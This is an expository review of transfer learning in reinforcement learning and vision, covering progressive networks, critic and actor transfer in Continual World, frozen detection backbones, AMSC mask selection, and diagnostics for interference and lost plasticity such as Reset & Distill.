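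### What an untrained column can do

Rusu and colleagues compared progressive networks with four baselines in three settings. The first used altered versions of the Atari game Pong, with added noise, new background colours, or a zoomed or flipped picture. The second used Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as source games and 12 other Atari games as targets. In the third, agents explored 3D mazes, collecting apples and strawberries and avoiding lemons and mushrooms.

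The transfer score is the area under an agent's learning curve as a percentage of the area for an agent trained from scratch, so 100% means no transfer. The table gives the mean over target tasks, with the median in brackets.

| Agent | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1: one column, from scratch | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Baseline 2: one column, head-only training | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
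| Baseline 3: one column, fine-tuning | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Baseline 4: two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 (183) | 140 (111) | – |
| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 (116) | – |

Baseline 4 is the most informative control. Its first column was never trained, yet the agent scored 134% on the Pong variants and 185% in the mazes, relative to training from scratch. That comparison alone would suggest strong positive transfer, although there was no source task. One plausible explanation is that random features still carry information about the image that the new column can use, and that the lateral connections add trainable weights.

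The two-column progressive network has the same architecture as baseline 4, so the gap between them measures what source training added. On the Pong variants, that gap accounts for 75 points of the network's 109-point lead over training from scratch. In the mazes, the median gap is only 7 points of a 15-point lead. The mean there is far higher than the median, probably because scores are divided by the scratch agent's reward, which was very low in a few mazes. On Atari the random column didn't help, so extra capacity is an unlikely explanation for the progressive network's gain. The networks with three and four columns have no random counterparts, however, so the small rise from 132% to 141% could come from extra source games or from extra size.

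Progressive networks did not clearly beat fine-tuning on Atari, where the two-column version scored 132% and fine-tuning 133%. Differences of a few points mean little because each score averages the best 3 of 25 runs. Progressive networks were more consistent, with positive transfer on 8 of the 12 target games and negative transfer on 2, while fine-tuning showed positive transfer on 5. On Gopher, fine-tuning from Seaquest did worse than training from scratch, but the progressive network did not.

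### Which layers the new column uses

Because column 1 stays intact, an experimenter can measure how much the finished network relies on it. Rusu and colleagues added random noise to one layer of one column, scaled to the normal variation of its activations, and found the amount of noise that halved the game score. The more the network relies on a layer, the less noise is needed to halve the score. The layer's sensitivity is 1 divided by the variance of that noise, and each column's share is its sensitivity divided by the total over all columns. If halving the score takes a variance of .5 in column 1 and a variance of 2 in column 2, their sensitivities are 2 and .5, and column 1 has 80% of the total.

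This was too slow to use widely, so they also derived a faster measure from the Fisher information:

$$\hat F_{k,i}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \hat h_{k,i,m}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and $\hat h_{k,i,m}$ is the rescaled activation of feature *m* in layer *i* of column *k*. The value is large when a tiny change in the feature shifts the action probabilities a lot. Dividing by the total over columns gives each column's share. The two measures agreed closely on the Pong variants.

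The results match what one would expect from the games:

- From Pong to a horizontally flipped Pong, the network reused both convolutional layers but largely relearned the fully connected layer, because the paddle and ball were now in different places.
- From Pong to a zoomed version, it reused the lowest visual layer and learned new features in the next one.
- From Pong to a noisy version, it relearned some low-level vision. In the opposite direction, all of the vision carried over, presumably because filters that cope with noise also work without it.

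Across 72 three-column networks trained on Atari games, the best results came from combining old visual features with some new ones. The worst negative transfer occurred when the new column depended entirely on the old visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that ready-made features may lead training quickly to a poor solution, or may be good enough for a mediocre policy that then stops exploring. A high sensitivity share therefore shows only that a network uses its source features, whether or not they help.

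### Carrying over the critic, the actor and the first moves

The agents in these experiments have several parts, and the source task may help some more than others. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) tested the parts separately on the robot-arm tasks of Continual World. They used all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, including the ten that pair a task with itself, with ten seeds.

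Their agent, a soft actor-critic, has an actor that chooses movements and a critic that estimates future reward. It normally begins each task with 10,000 random movements to collect initial experience. For each pair, the researchers carried over the critic's weights, the actor's weights or the exploration policy, which means using the old policy instead of the random movements. They didn't freeze the carried-over weights. The scores below are forward transfer scores, and a pair counts as better or worse if its 90% confidence interval excludes zero.

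| What the agent carried over | Forward transfer (90% interval) | Pairs better | Pairs worse | Pairs unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | .20 (.17 to .23) | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| Actor | .06 (.03 to .10) | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Exploration policy | .09 (.06 to .13) | 28 | 9 | 63 |
| All three | .35 (.31 to .38) | 70 | 1 | 29 |
| Critic, with only its output layer trained | −1.29 (−1.33 to −1.25) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

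With 90% intervals, about five pairs in a hundred would look worse by chance even if there were no real effects, so the occasional losses from carrying over the critic or the actor may not be real. The critic matters most, and the three gains add up almost exactly (.20 + .06 + .09 = .35). The gains from the other combinations also add up to within 5%. Wołczyk and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and don't explain it, but it suggests that a designer can improve each component separately.

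The critic scored higher with a new output layer (.20) than with its old one (.15), but the actor scored higher with its old one (.12) than with a new one (.06). When the agent carried over only the exploration policy, following it for 5,000 steps gave a score of .13, but following it for 50,000 steps gave about zero.

Training only the critic's head made learning worse in all 100 pairs. An agent that never succeeded would score −1.29 on a task where an agent trained from scratch averaged about .56, so these agents were probably learning almost nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues then froze different sets of the critic's four hidden layers and trained the rest.

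| Frozen critic layers, counted from the input | Forward transfer |
|---|---|
| None | .20 |
| 3 and 4 | .07 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −.28 |
| 1 and 2 | −.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −.82 |
| All four | −1.29 |

Freezing the layers nearest the input did more damage than freezing the later ones, the reverse of the usual finding with images. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes first-layer image features as general and last-layer features as specific to the task. A lack of trainable weights can't explain the reversal, because freezing layers 1 and 2 leaves about 131,000 hidden-layer weights trainable, nearly twice as many as freezing layers 3 and 4.

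The inputs may be the reason. A camera image always contains edges, but this robot receives only 12 numbers, the coordinates of its gripper and of the objects for the current task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the critic's later layers learn fairly abstract skills, which the network has to connect to the inputs in a new way for each new task. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions, and the actor learns from the critic, so a rigid critic may harm both its own learning and the actor's. Wołczyk and colleagues tested only one algorithm on one benchmark.

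ClonEx-SAC applies these findings to longer sequences of tasks by reusing whole policies. It trains the actor to keep imitating its earlier policies so that it doesn't forget them. At the start of each task, it tries every old policy and uses the best one to collect the first experience. On ten tasks followed by the same ten again, it scored .54 for forward transfer, against .36 for imitation alone. On the ten tasks without the repeat, the scores were .44 and .41. Choosing the best old policy therefore helped mainly when the agent had already learned the same task.

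### When a frozen backbone beats fine-tuning

Freezing looks better in object detection. Kaiming He and colleagues found that detectors trained from scratch eventually catch up with fine-tuned ones. In *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*, Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin suspected that long fine-tuning was erasing a real advantage of pretraining, because the backbone's weights drift further from their pretrained values as training goes on.

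The test used three detectors of increasing size, each with a ResNet-101 backbone pretrained on either ImageNet or JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million loosely labelled images. The backbone was frozen, and only the rest of the detector was trained, for 600 passes through COCO. The scores are average precision.

| Detector | Weights left to train when frozen | Scratch | Fine-tuned, ImageNet | Frozen, ImageNet | Fine-tuned, JFT-300M | Frozen, JFT-300M |
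|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN | 21.9 million | 48.4 | 48.6 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 43.1 |
| NAS-FPN | 40.9 million | 47.2 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| NAS-FPN with cascade | 71.3 million | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |

Freezing lowered the score by 6.5 points with the smallest detector, made no difference with the middle one and raised it by 0.7 with the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that frozen features are useful only if the rest of the detector has enough capacity to adapt them. Replacing ImageNet with a source more than 200 times larger also favored freezing. It raised every frozen score by 1.0 but the fine-tuned scores by at most 0.1. This fits the idea that long fine-tuning removes what the network learned from the larger source.

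Each combination has a single score, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The pattern across the table is stronger evidence, and so are the results on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, many of them rare. Freezing a different backbone on LVIS raised average precision by 2.9 points on rare classes and by 0.1 on frequent ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the pretrained backbone contains features that would take many labelled boxes to learn and that fine-tuning easily damages.

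However, adding small trainable layers, called residual adapters, to the frozen ImageNet backbone of the largest detector raised the score from 51.8 to 53.0, so freezing everything was not the best option. As in a progressive network, the new layers learned to modify the output of the old weights, which stayed unchanged.

### Choosing earlier policies by similarity

A progressive network connects every old column to the new one, which becomes wasteful as the number of tasks grows. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition (AMSC), which selects a few old policies and sets a weight for each.

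All tasks share one policy network whose weights never change. Each task learns a mask that switches individual weights on or off. The mask comes from a set of adjustable scores, and a weight is on if its score is zero or higher. When a task ends, AMSC freezes its scores and adds them to a library. On a new task, it repeats the following steps during training:

1. Take a sample of recent states, actions and rewards, and convert it into a list of numbers that summarises the task. The numbers record how far a fixed set of 50 reference points would have to move to match the sample.
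2. Calculate the cosine similarity between this list and the one stored for each earlier task.
3. Standardise the similarities, subtract a common threshold, and set anything below zero to zero. The threshold makes the remaining weights add up to 1.
4. Combine the selected old scores with the new task's own scores. With *m* old masks selected, the new one gets a weight of 1/(*m* + 1) and the old ones share the rest.

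Suppose four earlier tasks have similarities of .9, .8, .3 and .2. Standardising gives 1.15, .82, −.82 and −1.15. A threshold of .49 leaves weights of .66 and .34 for the two most similar tasks and zero for the others. The new mask then gets .33 of the total weight, and the masks from those two tasks get .44 and .22.

This arrangement always reuses at least one old mask, even if none is relevant. The similarities are relative, so at least one old mask always passes the threshold, and the old masks together always get at least half the weight. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when an agent should reuse nothing to future work.

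The experiments used seven seeds on three sequences: 28 decision-tree tasks, 16 grid-world navigation tasks and the ten Continual World robot tasks. Each table cell gives average performance during training, then the forward transfer score.

| Method | Decision trees | Grid worlds | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | .22 / 0 | .23 / 0 | .41 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning | .36 / .22 | .30 / .10 | .34 / −7.12 |
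| Replay of surprising past experience | .96 / .95 | .42 / −.13 | – |
| Mask-BLC (learned weights for all old masks) | .27 / .10 | .55 / .23 | .53 / .12 |
| AMSC | .94 / .94 | .73 / .54 | .48 / −1.21 |
| AMSC with randomly chosen old masks | .35 / .13 | .36 / .08 | – |

AMSC did very well on the decision trees, but each of those tasks extends the solution of an easier one, so the library almost always contains a useful policy. Replay was slightly better, although it lost much of its performance on earlier tasks, a loss that AMSC's frozen masks prevent. In the first fifth of training on each decision-tree task, two versions of replay scored .86 and .91, against .86 for AMSC.

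The grid-world score is less reliable because it depends on how many samples AMSC used to summarise a task. The sample size used for the main result gave a forward transfer score of .54, while the four other sizes tested gave scores between .23 and .43. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show how they chose the main settings.

On the robot arm, AMSC had a poor forward transfer score of −1.21, but its average performance was higher than that of training from scratch (.48 against .41). Nath and colleagues point out that the formula magnifies small losses on tasks that the scratch agent learns easily. A progressive network scored −.31 on the same sequence, measured against a scratch agent with the progressive network's own, smaller architecture.

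Mask-BLC's lead over AMSC is a clearer sign of a problem. Nath and colleagues attribute it to AMSC weighting the masks the same way in every layer. Mask-BLC learned to give the new mask about .87 of the weight in the actor's middle layers but only .01 in the layer that outputs movements. Another difference could matter as much. AMSC trained a separate critic for each of these tasks, while Mask-BLC reused masks in its critics as well as its actor, and critics provided most of the transfer in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues.

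The similarity scores correlated with separately measured transfer between pairs of tasks (.67 on the deeper decision trees and .48 in the grid worlds). But selecting masks by that measured transfer gave a lower forward transfer score on the decision trees (.72) than selecting them by similarity (.94), so the best single sources evidently don't always make the best combination.

### Faster learning without reused features

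Pretrained weights can speed up learning even when the features learned on the source task are useless for the target task. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) showed this by fine-tuning an ImageNet network on real photographs, clip art and simple line drawings, and training the same architecture from scratch on each. They then cut the target images into square blocks, shuffled the blocks and repeated the comparison. Smaller blocks leave fewer recognisable shapes, and one-pixel blocks preserve only the collection of pixel values.

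As the blocks got smaller, pretraining's relative advantage in final accuracy shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if the advantage came from reused visual features. It did not shrink this way on line drawings, which look least like ImageNet. Neyshabur and colleagues also measured learning speed as the average training accuracy over 100 passes (an area under the learning curve). The pretrained networks kept learning at a fairly steady speed as the blocks shrank, while the networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically.

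They conclude that much of the gain in speed comes from low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values, rather than from visual features. The experiment doesn't rule out that some of the gain comes from the overall scale of the pretrained weights, which earlier work on medical images had found to matter. In either case, faster learning is not evidence that a model reuses what it learned about shapes or objects from the source task.

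The researchers also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. The gain in learning speed levelled off after about ten passes through ImageNet, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuned networks stay close to their starting point. Accuracy didn't drop along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, but it did drop between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. On the photographs, two networks trained from scratch ended about four times as far apart as two fine-tuned ones.

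More recent work shows that staying close is not universal. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, compared networks pretrained on satellite data with networks pretrained on ordinary images. They split each weight matrix into directions ranked by strength and measured how well the 32 strongest directions matched before and after fine-tuning:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\lVert U_{\text{before}}^{\top}U_{\text{after}}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V_{\text{before}}^{\top}V_{\text{after}}\rVert_F^2\Big), \qquad k = 32$$

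$U$ and $V$ hold the strongest output and input directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if fine-tuning preserved those directions and 0 if it replaced them all. The image networks averaged about .99 on ordinary image tasks, while the satellite networks averaged about .54 on satellite tasks. The satellite networks still beat the same networks without pretraining on these benchmarks, so pretraining helped even though fine-tuning replaced much of what they had learned from it.

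Because the two groups had different tasks, Turkoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned both on the same satellite images, using only the visible colours. DINOv3, pretrained on ordinary images, kept more of its structure than any satellite network and beat the best of them by 9.6 points on one benchmark and 7.0 on another.

Overlap can be a misleading guide to how well a network performs after fine-tuning. A network pretrained on optical images matched its radar counterpart at detecting deforestation from radar (both scored 54.1), although fine-tuning had rewritten its early and middle layers. On optical images of the sea, the radar network kept more of its structure but scored 40.7, while the optical network scored 63.6. High overlap can also mean that the learning rate was too low for the network to adapt. The main results use one fixed recipe, and in a few extra tests Turkoglu and colleagues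 found that a shared learning rate can leave some networks undertrained.

### Tests that separate reuse from a good start

To show that a model reuses its source task, an experimenter can replace the source with something uninformative, undo the target training in part of the network, or remove the source after training.

The random column in baseline 4 is an example of replacement, since it keeps the architecture but removes what was learned from the source. Shuffling the pretrained weights, as Eng did, is a stricter control because it also preserves their overall scale. A third version uses the wrong source. When Nath and colleagues chose old masks at random but kept their number and weights, forward transfer on the decision trees fell from .94 to .13. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of sources, not from the extra masks or the way of combining them.

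Resetting undoes part of the target training. After fine-tuning, the experimenter returns one module to its pretrained weights, leaves the others alone and tests the network again. Neyshabur and colleagues found that modules generally became more sensitive to such changes towards the output, and that the output layer itself was critical. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (the 2022 study) found few critical changes in networks with transferred weights, and reads this as a sign of reuse. (Researchers also reset parts of networks to restore their ability to learn, which is a treatment and not a test.)

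A module might pass this test because it hardly matters, so it's worth resetting it to random weights as well.

| Score with pretrained weights restored | Score with random weights | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Falls | The network still uses what the source task taught this module |
| Holds | Holds | The module contributes little |
| Falls | Falls | Target training changed the module in ways the network needs |

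Adding noise to a frozen source column or cutting its lateral connections after training measures how much the finished network depends on the source, not how much it benefited from it. Suppose a network scores 60 with its source column and 5 without it, while a network trained from scratch scores 80. The first network depends almost completely on the source but would have done better if trained from scratch, as with the Atari agents that learned no visual features of their own.

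Resets and removal need only a saved network and a test set, so they take little compute to run on every seed. Random columns, shuffled weights and wrong sources each need a full training run per seed, but only these three tests show how the learning curve would have looked without the source task.

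## When earlier learning slows or blocks the target task

At least three problems can make a fine-tuned network learn the target task more slowly than one trained from scratch, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Test | Result that points to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | This particular source task taught the network something that gets in the way | Keep the target task and swap the source task for others of the same length | The harm appears after some source tasks and not after others |
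| Loss of plasticity | Long training, on whatever task, left the network less able to learn | Lengthen the earlier training, then try several new target tasks | Learning gets worse on all of them, and more so after longer training |
| Lost skills | Early target training erased something useful before the network needed it | During fine-tuning, regularly test the model on the part of the target task it could already do | Success there starts high and collapses before normal training reaches that part |

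Resetting the whole network to random weights removes all three problems, so an improvement after a reset doesn't show which one was the cause. A network can also have more than one of them. For example, the EEG model LUNA's performance worsened during fine-tuning relative to an identical model that hadn't been pretrained, and any of the three problems could be the reason.

### Interference from one source task

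*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports a transfer failure in Meta-World, the collection of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks from which Continual World takes its ten. The experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored past experience, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from experience just collected by its current policy. With either algorithm, agents that started from random weights learned both push-wall (pushing an object around a wall) and window-close within 3 million steps.

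The agents then trained on three tasks in a row, for 3 million steps each: sweep-into (sweeping an object into a hole), push-wall and window-close. Fine-tuning failed completely on push-wall with both algorithms, but the same agents did far better on window-close. Ahn and colleagues argue that a network that had lost its general ability to learn would have failed on window-close too, so the failure must depend on which task came before. But window-close may be easy enough for even an impaired network to learn. A stronger test is to keep the target task the same and vary the task learned before it.

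A large-scale version of that test used 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch within 3 million steps, sorted into eight groups by the first word of their names. Three groups (Plate, Push and Sweep) each served as the source for all eight groups and as the target for all eight, which makes 39 different pairs. Each pair was run with two algorithms and ten seeds, for a total of 780 runs, and each seed drew a random task from each group. The score was the success rate on the second task after fine-tuning minus the success rate on that task when trained from scratch.

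With SAC, the pattern depended strongly on the tasks and their order:

- Plate tasks rarely caused harm or suffered it.
- Push tasks did little harm as source tasks, but agents learned them badly as target tasks.
- Sweep tasks both caused harm and suffered it.

Interference predicts this, since all the source tasks had the same length. PPO generally suffered more than SAC, both here and on 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. But the PPO networks in Meta-World were smaller than the SAC networks (two hidden layers of 128 units versus two of 256), so the algorithm may not fully explain the difference.

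The design can detect harm but hardly any benefit, because agents learn the chosen tasks almost perfectly from scratch. Even a source task that halved the training time would score about zero. This helps explain why the results look so much worse than the 2022 results on Continual World, where the scores took learning speed into account and carrying over a whole SAC agent usually helped. But the difference in measures can't explain the outright failures. The 2022 networks had four hidden layers instead of two, and neither study tests whether depth protects against interference.

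### Why plasticity remedies fell short, and what a reset achieves

Ahn and colleagues tried four known treatments for lost plasticity on the three-task sequence. ReDo resets neurons that have stopped responding, and InFeR preserves the variety of a network's internal features. CReLU changes the activation function so that training signals don't die out, and Wasserstein regularisation keeps the distribution of the weights close to that of a fresh network. With all four, success on push-wall stayed far below training from scratch, though they should have helped if lost plasticity had caused the failure. The usual signs of lost plasticity were also mixed. Many inactive neurons and a low variety of features suggested it, while large weight changes and a well-curved loss function suggested the opposite.

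Their own method, Reset & Distill, uses two actors and works as follows:

1. An online actor and its critic learn the new task from random weights.
2. The trained online actor generates a large set of examples of its behaviour, a million in the main experiments.
3. A separate offline actor learns to imitate those examples, along with 10,000 stored examples from each earlier task so that it doesn't forget them.
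4. The online actor and critic go back to random weights, and the next task begins.

The test used sequences of eight tasks. The Easy sequence contains only transitions that had shown no harm, the Hard sequence contains six harmful transitions, and the Random sequence puts eight tasks in random order. The table gives the average success rate on each task right after training on it, minus the success rate when training from scratch, first for SAC and then for PPO. ClonEx is the method that keeps imitating its earlier policies.

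| Method | Easy | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −.096 / −.379 | −.500 / −.624 | −.193 / −.425 |
| ClonEx | −.057 / −.425 | −.513 / −.608 | −.276 / −.438 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −.117 / −.075 | −.503 / −.462 | −.232 / −.286 |
| Reset & Distill | −.002 / +.025 | −.041 / +.025 | −.014 / +.013 |

The values in the last row are almost guaranteed to be near zero, because Reset & Distill learns every task from scratch. It avoids negative transfer but also gives up positive transfer, a limitation that Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative result is that the offline actor learned all eight tasks with little forgetting (.05 or less on average). Generating the examples takes up to a million extra steps per task, a third as many as the learning, and a comparison of total training time should include them.
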